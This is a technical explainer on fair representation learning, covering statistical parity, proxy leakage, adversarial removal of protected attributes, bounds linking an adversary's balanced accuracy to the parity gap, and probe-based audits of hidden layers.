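# Removing protected attributes from hidden representations to reach statistical parity: the adversary as a test and as a training signal

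## Statistical parity and what hidden layers reveal

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for turning records about people into vectors of numbers from which nobody can work out a chosen personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age. The aim is for any decision based only on these vectors to favour each group equally often. The methods grew out of concern over automated decisions about loans, insurance, hiring and advertising. Many use a second model to guess the characteristic from the vectors, and treat its failure as a sign that the information has been removed.

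A bank might use a neural network to decide on loans. The network processes an applicant's record (income, employment, address, payment history) in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The encoder is the part of the network up to a chosen hidden layer, and the vector it computes at that layer is the representation, Z. The rest of the network, the classifier head, turns Z into a decision, 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. The true label is 1 if the applicant would repay. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that the decision should not depend on. Here it splits applicants into two groups, 0 and 1.

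### The parity gap

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two rates. Suppose the bank makes the following decisions (the figures are invented).

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Would repay | 700 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 630 | 180 |
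| Approved and would default | 60 | 40 |
| Approved in total | 690 | 220 |
| Approval rate | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The parity gap is 0.69 − 0.55 = 0.14. Some papers use the ratio of the two rates instead. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) generalises the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", which treats a rate for one group that is at most 0.8 of the other's as evidence of disparate impact. This bank's ratio is 0.55/0.69 ≈ 0.797, just below that threshold.

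The table also shows why people disagree about parity. The base rate of a group is the share whose true label is positive, here 0.70 in group 0 and 0.50 in group 1. In both groups the bank approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It therefore satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this criterion as an alternative to parity. The whole gap of 0.14 comes from the base rates, since (0.90 − 0.20) × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.14. A bank that never made a mistake would have a larger gap, 0.20. Hardt, Price and Srebro count this against parity, because parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ.

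That argument assumes the labels are correct. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of bail decisions, where the records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime, so heavier policing of a group raises its recorded rate. Equalized odds computed on such labels is distorted too. Parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels, but for the same reason it can't measure whether the bank picked the right people within each group.

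### Why deleting the column fails

Deleting the column that records A is the obvious remedy, but it rarely works because other columns carry the same information. These columns are called proxies or, in an older term, "redundant encodings". Address is the classic proxy in lending, where redlining means refusing financial services to whole neighbourhoods whose residents are mostly poor or people of color.

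Suppose that 80% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 live in a certain district, and that the bank refuses everyone there and approves everyone else. The rule does not use A, yet it approves 90% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, a gap of 0.70. The district can also be used to predict A. Guessing "group 1" for its residents and "group 0" for everyone else is correct for 80% of group 1 and 90% of group 0. The average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

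Group membership may remain in a bank's data even if the bank also drops the address. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) argues that when months or years of online activity are on file, membership may be "embedded holographically in the history", so that no single column accounts for it. The paper cites a study of Facebook friendships that found a threshold for predicting whether a man is interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Deleting the profile field for sexual preference would hide very little, and the people running the system may not know that the encoding exists.

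Feldman and colleagues describe a test involving an employer, Alice, who uses only the permitted columns, and an inspector, Bob, who cannot see her algorithm. Bob tries to predict the protected attribute from the same columns. If he cannot, Alice's decisions on that data are fair by his measure, whatever her algorithm does. They also noticed that a better classifier makes Bob's test more sensitive, so the progress in machine learning that lets an employer exploit subtle proxies also helps an inspector find them.

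Hidden layers raise the same problem in a more concentrated form. An encoder combines many columns, each perhaps a weak proxy, and training keeps whatever helps to predict repayment. When base rates differ, some group information helps. A representation leaks if a classifier can use it to recover A at better than chance level for people it has not seen before. Even a representation that holds only the true label leaks in this sense. Guessing "group 0" for those who would repay and "group 1" for those who would not is right for about 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for chance.

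### Why clean the representation

Another option is to leave the hidden layers alone and correct the decisions. Hardt and colleagues do this for equalized odds by adjusting a finished model's output separately for each group. This takes little compute and no retraining, but it corrects one decision at a time, and whoever makes the decision must know each applicant's group.

If Z has the same distribution in both groups, a property called marginal invariance, then every head that takes only Z as input, including any built later, approves the same share of each group. When the distributions match only approximately, the accuracy of the best possible predictor of A from Z still limits the gap in approval rates. These guarantees don't cover heads that take other inputs. For example, a lender who combines the cleaned vectors with applicants' addresses reintroduces proxies for A.

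The appeal is clearest when one party holds the data and another makes the decisions. Dwork and her co-authors took their example from a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences". A credit card company used a visitor's segment to choose which card to show. They call the network the data owner, a trusted party, and the card company the vendor, which nobody needs to know or trust. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, later distinguished indifferent vendors, who want accurate predictions and don't care whether they are fair, from adversarial vendors, who want to discriminate. A credit bureau selling vectors to lenders could meet either kind, and could not easily tell which. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*,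 also saw a practical advantage in the split, because one party can handle fairness and another prediction.

The protection covers only the attribute the data owner had in mind. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the protected group is people with HIV. Suppose the owner's mapping sends everyone with AIDS to some region B of the output, along with a matching fraction of people without HIV. HIV-positive and HIV-negative people then land in B at the same rate, so parity holds. But an advertiser who refuses to deal with anyone in B excludes everyone with AIDS while losing only a little other business.

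### Prototype clusters

The framework of Dwork and her co-authors required someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and its mapping covered only the people already in the data. Zemel, Wu and colleagues turned the task into a learning problem in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). Chouldechova and Roth credit them with introducing fair representation learning.

Their encoder places K points, called prototypes, among the applicants' records. An applicant with record x belongs to prototype k with probability

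P(k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)),

where vₖ is the position of prototype k and d is a distance. Someone whose record lies close to one prototype belongs mostly to that one. The K membership probabilities are the representation. Training moves the prototypes so as to reduce a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the difference between the two groups' average memberships, added up over all prototypes;
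- the error in reconstructing each record from the prototypes;
- the error in predicting the true label.

The parity term on its own has a useless solution, which is to give everyone identical memberships. The other two terms rule that out.

The head computes an applicant's score as a weighted sum of the prototypes' scores, which lie between 0 and 1, using the applicant's memberships as weights. Two groups with equal average memberships therefore always have equal average scores. For example, if two prototypes have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the average memberships in both groups are 0.6 and 0.4, then each group's average score is 0.66.

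Equal averages do not guarantee equal distributions, however. Suppose everyone in group 0 has membership 0.5 in the first prototype, while half of group 1 has 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both groups average 0.5, but a lender who approves anyone above 0.6 would approve nobody from group 0 and half of group 1. The parity term protects against a vendor who receives only one prototype per applicant, drawn at random according to the memberships, but not against every use of the memberships themselves.

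The experiments used three datasets: 1,000 German bank customers with good or bad credit, 45,222 people from the Adult census data with income above or below $50,000, and 147,473 patients who did or did not spend time in hospital. The protected attribute was sex in the census data and age in the other two. After training, Zemel and colleagues fitted a new predictor to infer the protected attribute from the memberships. On all three datasets, its accuracy was much closer to 0.5 than that of a predictor that used the raw records. In the census data, each prototype's average membership differed between the sexes by at most 0.0027.

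They noted that the first of these results depends on the method of prediction. Their predictor was a weighted sum of memberships. In the 0.5 versus 0.9-and-0.1 example, with groups of equal size, any such sum scores exactly at chance, while a pair of thresholds separates the groups perfectly. The small difference in average memberships would not reveal that pattern either.

They also tested the representation on a new task. They trained it to predict income, with age removed from the input, and then used the memberships to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the raw records, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap fell by more than 97%. This is a small-scale test of the data owner's case, but only with an indifferent vendor.

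### An opponent that predicts what should be absent

Zemel and colleagues measured group information with a fixed formula. The idea of measuring it with a trained adversary came from work originally unrelated to fairness. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) wanted a network to represent its input with statistically independent units. He gave each unit a predictor that estimates its value from all the other units. Training adjusts the predictors to reduce their error and the units to increase it. If no predictor does better than a constant guess, the units share no information that the predictors can detect.

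Schmidhuber's own example shows why the qualification matters. In it, a third unit is on exactly when only one of two other units is on. A linear predictor cannot detect this relation, so training does not push the units to remove it. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes the method as a minimax game, in which one network maximises the quantity that another minimises. Generative adversarial networks, the image-producing models that made adversarial training popular after 2014, have the same structure.

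Domain adaptation, which brought the idea closer to groups of people, deals with models trained on one kind of data (the source domain) and used on another (the target domain). An example is a spam filter trained on one set of users' email and installed for a new user. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues bounded the target error by the source error plus a measure of the distance between the two domains in the representation, plus terms for sample size and for how well any single classifier can perform on both domains. They estimated this distance by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If the classifier's lowest error is e, the distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly.

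One experiment used a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, moving from financial news to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance between the domains was 1.796, which corresponds to a domain classifier that is wrong about 5% of the time, and the labelling error on the new domain was 0.253. A random projection of the features cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the labelling error to 0.561, because it scrambled the information needed for labelling along with the information about the domain. A representation built from words that are used similarly in both domains reached a distance of 0.211 with an error of 0.216. A lender's representation can likewise hide a protected attribute easily if it also discards the information needed for the lender's task.

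In 2014 this test became part of training. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) trained a domain classifier alongside the main network and adjusted the features to increase the classifier's error while keeping them useful for the task. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) likewise required a hidden layer with no information about which domain an input came from. Replacing "domain" with "group" gives a method for statistical parity, and Edwards and Storkey made that substitution a year later, crediting both Schmidhuber and the work on domain adaptation. A little leftover domain information is harmless in domain adaptation if the model works well on the new data, but in lending a hostile vendor would exploit leftover information about group.

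A classifier that predicts A from Z can thus serve as an adversary during training or as a probe (some papers call it an attacker) afterwards. The encoder keeps changing to reduce the adversary's success, whereas a probe is newly trained after the encoder is frozen. Ganin and Lempitsky's domain classifier was an adversary. The classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to measure distance was a probe, as was the predictor that Zemel's group fitted after training.

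When an adversary ends training at chance level, the encoder has had all of training to adapt to it. A probe is trained after the encoder is fixed, as is any model built by someone who buys the finished vectors, so the encoder can't adapt to either. Madras and colleagues want the adversary to be as strong as possible because a data owner who relies on a weak one will underestimate what a hostile vendor can do. Chouldechova and Roth similarly warn that a user whose model is more powerful than the one that cleaned the data may be able to recover the protected attribute.

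## How predicting the attribute limits the parity gap

When even the best classifier can hardly tell the two groups apart from Z, a lender who uses only Z has to approve them at similar rates. The precise statement is

|P(g = 1 | A = 0) − P(g = 1 | A = 1)| ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1.

Here g is any classifier that turns Z into an approval (1) or a refusal (0), so the left side is its parity gap. In the theorem, an adversary is any function h that guesses the applicant's group from Z, whether or not anyone trains an encoder against it. BA(h) is its balanced accuracy, and h* is the adversary with the highest balanced accuracy. The limit is 0 if h* does no better than random guessing, at 0.5, and rises to 1 if h* is always right, which is no restriction because a parity gap can't exceed 1.

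Feldman and colleagues proved an early result of this kind for the ratio of the two approval rates. In *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), McNamara, Ong and Williamson proved the inequality above for every decision that uses only the representation. The short proof below is Madras and colleagues' version.

### Turning a classifier into an adversary

Suppose g approves a share a₀ of group 0 and a share a₁ of group 1, and a₀ is at least as large as a₁. Reverse every decision to get an adversary, h = 1 − g. It guesses "group 0" for everyone g approves and "group 1" for everyone g refuses, so it is right about a share a₀ of group 0 and a share 1 − a₁ of group 1. Its balanced accuracy is

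BA(h) = ½(a₀ + 1 − a₁) = ½ + ½(a₀ − a₁),

and therefore a₀ − a₁ = 2·BA(h) − 1. Up to this point everything is an equality. The inequality comes from the last step, which is that h* does at least as well as this particular h. If g favours group 1 instead, the same argument works with h = g.

At the bank with approval rates of 0.69 and 0.55, guessing "group 0" for approved applicants and "group 1" for the rest is right for 69% of group 0 and 45% of group 1. The balanced accuracy is therefore 0.57, and 2 × 0.57 − 1 equals the gap of 0.14. The same formula holds for the district rule, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.70.

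The proof doesn't depend on how g works, so the limit holds for a linear score, a deep network or a hand-written rule. It also holds for classifiers on later layers of the same network, since these are classifiers on Z too. Madras and colleagues extend it to lenders who decide partly at random. Such a lender in effect draws one fixed rule from a set of rules. The lender's gap is the size of the average of the rules' signed differences in approval rates, which can't exceed the largest gap among the rules.

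With more than two groups, the usual measure is the largest gap between any pair, and the theorem applies to each pair separately. A similar limit holds for equalized odds when the adversary also receives the true label as input.

### The best adversary and the total variation distance

It is easy to describe h* if Z can take only a few values. Let p₀(z) be the share of group 0 with value z, and p₁(z) the share of group 1. Guessing "group 0" at z adds p₀(z)/2 to the balanced accuracy, and guessing "group 1" adds p₁(z)/2. The best adversary picks the larger at every value, so

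BA(h*) = ½ Σ max(p₀(z), p₁(z)),

the form that Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, use for encoders with finitely many outputs. For continuous vectors the rule is the same with densities in place of shares, as Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) prove in *Fair Normalizing Flows*.

The limit, 2·BA(h*) − 1, equals the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. Every classifier g defines an event, "Z is one of the values that g approves", and its parity gap is the difference between the probabilities of that event in the two groups. The total variation distance is therefore the largest parity gap that any classifier on Z can have. By the theorem, this gap is at most 2·BA(h*) − 1. A lender who approves exactly the people h* assigns to group 0 has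 a parity gap of that size, so the two quantities are equal, and no smaller limit could hold for every classifier.

### An example with three values

Suppose an encoder has only three possible outputs, and the groups are spread over them as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of group 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
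| Guess by h* | group 0 | group 0 | group 1 |

The best adversary is right for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. Its balanced accuracy is 0.60, so the parity gap can be at most 0.20. Approving values 1 and 2 reaches this limit, since it accepts 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. Approving value 3 alone gives the same gap in the other direction. None of the eight ways to choose which values to approve gives a larger gap.

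A slightly worse adversary guesses "group 1" on value 2 as well as on value 3. It is right for 50% of group 0 and 65% of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.575. With this number, the formula would give a limit of 0.15, but the lender who approves values 1 and 2 exceeds it. Reversing that lender's decisions gives an adversary with a balanced accuracy of 0.60, and the proof requires an adversary at least that good. Only h* is guaranteed to be at least as good as every adversary built this way, so only h* gives an upper limit.

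Any adversary weaker than the best possible one makes the representation look safer than it is. McNamara and colleagues point out that this creates a perverse incentive, because a data user who cares only about accurate predictions may prefer to test with a weak learner that makes the representation appear fair.

Computing h* requires the probability of every representation in each group. Balunović and colleagues describe these probabilities as intractable to compute for a neural encoder, because many inputs can map to the same vector. Jovanović and colleagues add that h* is also hard to approximate accurately from data.

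### From a probe's accuracy to a parity gap

A real probe gives a lower limit on the worst-case parity gap. Suppose its balanced accuracy is b. A lender can use the probe as a decision rule by approving everyone it assigns to group 0, and the equality in the proof then gives a parity gap of 2b − 1. A balanced accuracy of 0.55 therefore means a gap of 0.10 is possible, 0.60 means 0.20, and 0.75 means 0.50. A better probe can only raise this limit. If a probe scores below 0.5, its guesses can be reversed, which turns 0.40 into 0.60. The estimate of b comes from a finite sample of people the probe has not seen, so it has some sampling error.

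The conversion works only if the probe maximises balanced accuracy. In the three-value example, suppose group 0 has 1,000 members and group 1 has 400, as at the bank. Even among the 360 people with value 3, 200 belong to group 0, so a probe that maximises plain accuracy guesses "group 0" for everybody and is right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, from which one could wrongly conclude that the representation contains nothing about group, although a lender can still produce a gap of 0.20. Madras and colleagues had the same difficulty with health insurance records, where guessing the larger age group for every patient is right about 74% of the time.

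McNamara and colleagues state h* in a form that corrects for this. It predicts "group 1" whenever group 1's share among people with that representation is at least its share in the whole population. Here group 1 makes up 29% of the population and 22%, 25% and 44% of the people at the three values, so the rule predicts group 1 only at value 3. A probe that outputs reasonable probabilities may therefore need only a different cutoff.

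The bank's own decisions are a kind of probe. Their gap of 0.14 shows that the distance between the groups' representations is at least 0.14, but another lender could produce a larger gap from the same vectors. Madras and colleagues point out that an ideal adversary that sees only the final decisions measures the gap of that one classifier, so training against it amounts to adding the gap to the training loss. If the adversary sees Z itself, training also works to reduce the gap of classifiers that nobody has built yet.

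### Why invariance is sufficient but not necessary

Under marginal invariance the total variation distance is 0, so every classifier's gap is also 0, provided that neither the classifier head nor the decision threshold uses A. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) states both conditions. A lender who sets a lower threshold for one group can create a gap even when the vectors are perfectly invariant.

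A classifier can satisfy parity even when its representation reveals the group. If we append one more number, equal to A, to an invariant representation, a probe can recover the group every time, and the limit on the parity gap rises from 0 to 1. Yet a head that ignores the extra number still satisfies parity. Parikh and colleagues argue more generally that being able to recover group membership from a representation does not by itself explain unfair results. Invariance is necessary only to guarantee that *every* head on Z satisfies parity, since a total variation distance above 0 means that at least one head does not.

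A gap of 0 at one threshold does not mean that the scores are independent of the protected attribute, a point *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) makes formally. Suppose half of group 0 has a score of 0.2 and half 0.6, while half of group 1 has 0.4 and half 0.9. A lender who approves scores above 0.5 accepts 50% of each group. If the lender later raises the threshold to 0.7, the rates become 0% and 50%.

Both the limit and invariance also belong to a particular population. Parikh and colleagues prove that marginal invariance can disappear when the base rate of one group changes, even if the encoder stays the same and people with a given label and group look the same as before. Say an encoder has two outputs, high and low, and at first gives "high" to half of each group:

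- in group 0, where 70% would repay, it gives "high" to 65% of those who would repay and 15% of those who would default;
- in group 1, where 50% would repay, it gives "high" to 80% and 20% respectively.

If a recession cuts the base rate of group 1 to 40%, only 44% of that group gets "high", and approving everyone who gets "high" produces a gap of 0.06. A balanced accuracy measured before the recession would not reflect this gap.

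### Ratios of approval rates

The early result by Feldman and colleagues concerns the 80 percent rule. Let β be the approval rate of the disadvantaged group. If the ratio of approval rates is exactly 0.8, the other group's rate is 1.25β, so the difference is β/4 and the matching adversary has a balanced accuracy of ½ + β/8. They proved that a dataset allows a violation of the rule exactly when some predictor of the protected attribute reaches this balanced accuracy. For the bank, β is 0.55, so the threshold is 0.569. The bank's decisions have a balanced accuracy of 0.57, just above the threshold, which is consistent with their ratio of just under 0.8.

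The threshold approaches 0.5 as β falls, so violations become harder to detect in highly selective decisions. At β = 0.04 it is 0.505, too close to chance to distinguish with a modest sample. Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β.

A balanced accuracy near 0.5 therefore guarantees nothing about the ratio of the groups' approval rates. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves this with an extreme case, a classifier that rejects everyone. A less artificial case is a lender who approves one applicant in a thousand from group 0 and none from group 1. The gap is 0.001 and the balanced accuracy is 0.5005, but the ratio is 0.

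McNamara and colleagues found that the worst possible ratio of acceptance rates depends on the single most revealing value of the representation, however few people have it. In the three-value example, this is value 3. Approving only people with value 3 accepts 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, a ratio of 0.5. Approving people with value 1 or 2 instead gives the same difference of 0.20 but a ratio of 0.75. Someone who has to satisfy the 80 percent rule therefore needs a limit on the ratio as well as on the difference.

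### Two ways to score the adversary

Edwards and Storkey had already published a version of the bound for adversarial training in 2015, using the H-divergence, a distance measure from domain adaptation. It is defined for a family H of classifiers, such as all networks of a certain size, that contains the reverse of each of its members. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap that any member of H produces. A lender whose classifier is in H therefore has a gap of at most half the H-divergence.

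If H contains every possible classifier, half the H-divergence is the total variation distance, so the limit on the parity gap is unchanged. With a smaller family, the limit covers fewer classifiers. In the example, the largest gap among classifiers that cannot separate value 2 from value 3 is 0.15, so the weaker adversary, with a balanced accuracy of 0.575, is the best in that family. Its limit of 0.15 is correct for lenders who also cannot separate the two values, but wrong for a lender who can. A data owner could choose a very flexible family to cover more lenders, but estimating the divergence from a sample would then require a larger allowance for error, which shrinks only as the sample grows.

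Edwards and Storkey do not train their adversary on the H-divergence directly. They use cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises the adversary according to how little probability it gave to the correct group. Each person counts equally in this loss, so a large group dominates it. Madras and colleagues replace it with an objective that averages within each group first:

L(h) = (share of group 0 that h guesses correctly) + (share of group 1 that h guesses correctly) − 1.

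This is 2·BA(h) − 1, so one can read the adversary's score directly as a parity gap. They also construct an artificial dataset with groups of unequal size on which cross-entropy steers the adversary wrongly and the group-normalised objective does not. The new objective still needs the best adversary, because if training stops at a weaker one, the score is only a lower limit on the worst case.

### Limits from mutual information

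A different approach measures how much Z reveals about A without reference to any classifier. The mutual information I(Z; A) is the average reduction in uncertainty about a person's group from seeing their representation. It is 0 exactly when Z and A are independent. It was already common to use it as a stand-in for parity, on the grounds that no processing of Z can add information about A. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, objected that this fact alone implies nothing about the size of the parity gap, and proved the missing link:

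I(Z; A) ≥ (1 − π)·f(πΔ) + π·f((1 − π)Δ).

Here π is the share of group 1 in the population, Δ is the parity gap of any classifier on Z, and f is a strictly increasing function, with f(V) close to V²/2 for small V. The right side grows with Δ, so the gap must be small when the mutual information is small. In the proof, the first step is that the gap is at most the distance between the two groups' distributions. Second, the mutual information is a weighted average of each group's divergence from the distribution of the whole population. Third, by a known inequality, such a divergence cannot be small when the distance is large.

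The bound is looser than it needs to be. Gupta and colleagues measure distance as the sum of |p₀(z) − p₁(z)| over all values of z, which is twice the total variation distance. The gap is at most half of that sum, so 2Δ can replace Δ on the right side. With groups of equal size, the three-value example has a mutual information of 0.0248 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the formulas give the following limits.

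| Method | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| Best adversary (exact) | 0.20 |
| Gupta and colleagues, as published | 0.44 |
| Gupta and colleagues, with 2Δ in place of Δ | 0.22 |
| McNamara and colleagues, conditional entropy | 0.22 |

The last row comes from a theorem published four years before that of Gupta and colleagues. McNamara and colleagues bounded the gap using the conditional entropy H(A | Z), the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing Z. They wanted an alternative to the balanced-accuracy limit because small errors in the estimated probabilities can flip the guesses of h*. Their formula is

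Δ ≤ 1 − q / max(π, 1 − π),

where q is the probability, between 0 and ½, at which a biased coin has the same uncertainty as H(A | Z). It works well for groups of equal size. With 1,000 people in one group and 400 in the other, however, it still allows a gap of 0.60 when Z and A are completely independent and the true limit is 0. The bound of Gupta and colleagues reaches 0 in that case whatever the sizes of the groups, which is a real improvement.

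Balunović and colleagues object that the bound of Gupta and colleagues gives no guarantee about how well the best adversary can recover the attribute. This seems too harsh. The proof limits the distance between the two distributions before introducing any particular classifier, and that distance determines BA(h*), so the bound does give a guarantee, though a loose one.

A weak adversary is also a problem when it is used to estimate mutual information. Subtracting the adversary's cross-entropy from the initial uncertainty about A gives an estimate that is never above the true value, but Gupta and colleagues warn that it can be arbitrarily far below when the family of adversaries is restricted. In the example, an adversary that cannot separate values 2 and 3 gives an estimate of at most 0.0116 nats, less than half the true amount. With this estimate, the tightened formula limits the parity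 gap to 0.15, but the lender who approves values 1 and 2 again exceeds the limit. Gupta and colleagues therefore train their encoder to reduce an upper estimate of the information, which they compute without an adversary.

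## Auditing a model by probing its hidden layers

An auditor can check a finished model by training probes to predict the protected attribute from its hidden layers. If a probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the attribute, and the probe's balanced accuracy can be converted into a parity gap that a classifier using that layer could have. The layer may still contain this information if the probe fails, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

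### The procedure

1. Freeze the model so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run each person's record through the model and save the vector at every layer of interest.
3. Split the people into training, validation and test sets, with nobody in more than one set.
4. Train several kinds of probe from scratch, including at least one linear and one nonlinear, and use the validation set to choose their settings.
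5. Run the chosen probes on the test set.
6. Report balanced accuracy or AUROC, with a confidence interval and the score of random guessing.

The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Like balanced accuracy, it is 0.5 for random guessing and does not depend on group sizes. But it uses no cutoff, so it does not convert directly into a parity gap. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, an AUROC of 0.78 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.71 at the best cutoff.

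Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, audited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way, using a version of Meta's open language model that they had fine-tuned to summarise hospital stays. A hospital might lock away the original notes but store vectors computed from them for search or monitoring. The researchers tested whether someone with only the vectors could infer a patient's recorded race. They split about 239,000 notes by patient and drew equal numbers from five race groups, with 4,000 per group for training the probes and 500 per group for testing them. The probes were a logistic regression, which is linear, and a small neural network. The linear probe had an accuracy of 0.230 (95% interval 0.214 to 0.247) on the model's last hidden vector before it starts writing. Chance with five equal groups is 0.20, so this vector leaks a small amount of information about recorded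 race.

This kind of audit needs attribute labels, both to train the probes and to score them. Liu and colleagues took race from administrative hospital records and left out patients whose race was unknown. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) audits vectors that represent people's voices. It excludes the 39% of speakers whose gender was recorded as undefined, non-binary or transgender, so its results don't cover those speakers.

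Random errors in the protected-attribute labels make a model appear to encode less about the attribute than it does. With two equal groups and a share e of labels wrong in each, a probe with a true balanced accuracy of b has a measured balanced accuracy of (1 − e)b + e(1 − b). If 10% of the labels are wrong, a true value of 0.75 is measured as 0.70.

### What each choice can hide

A linear probe can detect only what a weighted sum of the vector's numbers can express. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn to match images with text. Nearest-neighbour probes predicted race at close to chance for almost all the models, and linear probes failed on some of them, but small neural networks still recovered it. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the demographic information that linear classifiers can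 use from the representations of RAD-DINO, an X-ray encoder. A small neural network still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.994 afterwards, but a linear probe reached only 0.683, so an auditor using only the linear probe would have reported a large improvement.

A more flexible probe can score lower because it needs more data. On the hospital vector above, the neural network reached only 0.219, less than the linear probe. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) complain that published audits use different numbers of classifiers and do not always report their settings, which makes the results hard to compare. They propose using automated machine learning instead, which searches over preprocessing steps, types of model and settings. They also prove that a deterministic layer loses no information about the attribute if it maps different inputs to different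 vectors, so a probe that scores at chance on such a layer has failed to extract information that is still there.

Trying many probes risks a false positive, since the best of several random guessers will usually score above chance on a small test set. An auditor can avoid this by using the validation set to choose the probe, or can, as Parikh and colleagues do, widen the confidence interval to account for the number of probes tried.

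A larger test set lets the audit detect a smaller leak. With 250 test patients instead of 2,500, the interval around 0.230 would be about ±0.05 and would include chance. Sample size here means the number of people, not records. Olijslager and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.897 for a linear gender probe, with an interval from 0.894 to 0.899. An interval that narrow would require about 50,000 independent recordings, but their test set has 1,121 speakers, and recordings of the same voice are not independent. Counting each speaker once would give an interval of roughly ±0.018.

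The reported 0.897 is also plain accuracy, and always guessing "man" would score about 0.80, because men make up 80% of the speakers. If the test recordings have the same mix, the balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 0.74 (all of the men right, and 48% of the women) to 0.94 (all of the women right, and 87% of the men). The corresponding parity gap ranges from 0.48 to 0.87.

Repeated records also cause trouble in the split, because if images of one patient end up in both the training and the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the patient. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), one hospital's test set has 44,636 X-rays from 11,179 patients, about four each. Four of the study's ten public datasets contain no patient identifiers, so their users cannot rule out this overlap.

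Combining data from several hospitals can also make a probe's results misleading. In Lotfinia and colleagues' race comparison, all 552 Hispanic test patients and 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients came from one hospital, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from another. A probe trained on the combined images could predict race partly by recognising the hospital's equipment. Lotfinia and colleagues did not train probes for race, but their remedy of comparing groups within one hospital would also work for a probe.

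A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer is probed and how that layer is turned into one vector. A language model computes a hidden vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) of its input. Liu and colleagues probed both the last token's vector and the average over all tokens. Without any removal training, the linear probe's accuracy for race was about 0.23 on the last token and about 0.32 on the average. For gender, where chance is 0.50, it was 0.769 on the last token and 0.997 on the average. Accuracy also differed between neighbouring layers. When the prompt told the model to stay neutral about demographics, the neural-network probe recovered race from the averaged vectors with an accuracy of 0.266 at the last layer and 0.346 at the layer before it. Liu and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to probe the exact vector that other people will receive.

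### When the label gives the group away

Even a layer that holds only the true label leaks the protected attribute when base rates differ between groups, as in the bank example, so an auditor may want to know how much of a model's leakage comes from the label. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 2,000 people has a disease, and men make up 80% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it (invented figures).

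| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 800 | 200 |
| No disease | 200 | 800 |

In a first model, the hidden layer holds only the correct diagnosis. A probe that guesses "man" for everyone with the disease and "woman" for everyone else correctly classifies 80% of the men and 80% of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.80, although the layer contains no other information about gender.

In a second example, the model's layer also has a feature that is on for 70% of men and 30% of women, whether or not they have the disease. The best probe on all 2,000 people still scores only 0.80, because the feature never changes the best guess. Among healthy people with the feature on, for example, there are 140 men and 240 women, so "woman" remains the better guess. The AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.86, but neither figure shows how much of the leakage comes from the diagnosis.

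The auditor can separate the two sources by training and testing a probe only on people with the same label, or by drawing equal numbers of men and women from each class.

| Balanced accuracy of the best probe | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and extra feature |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Within each class | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 200 people from each cell | 0.50 | 0.70 |

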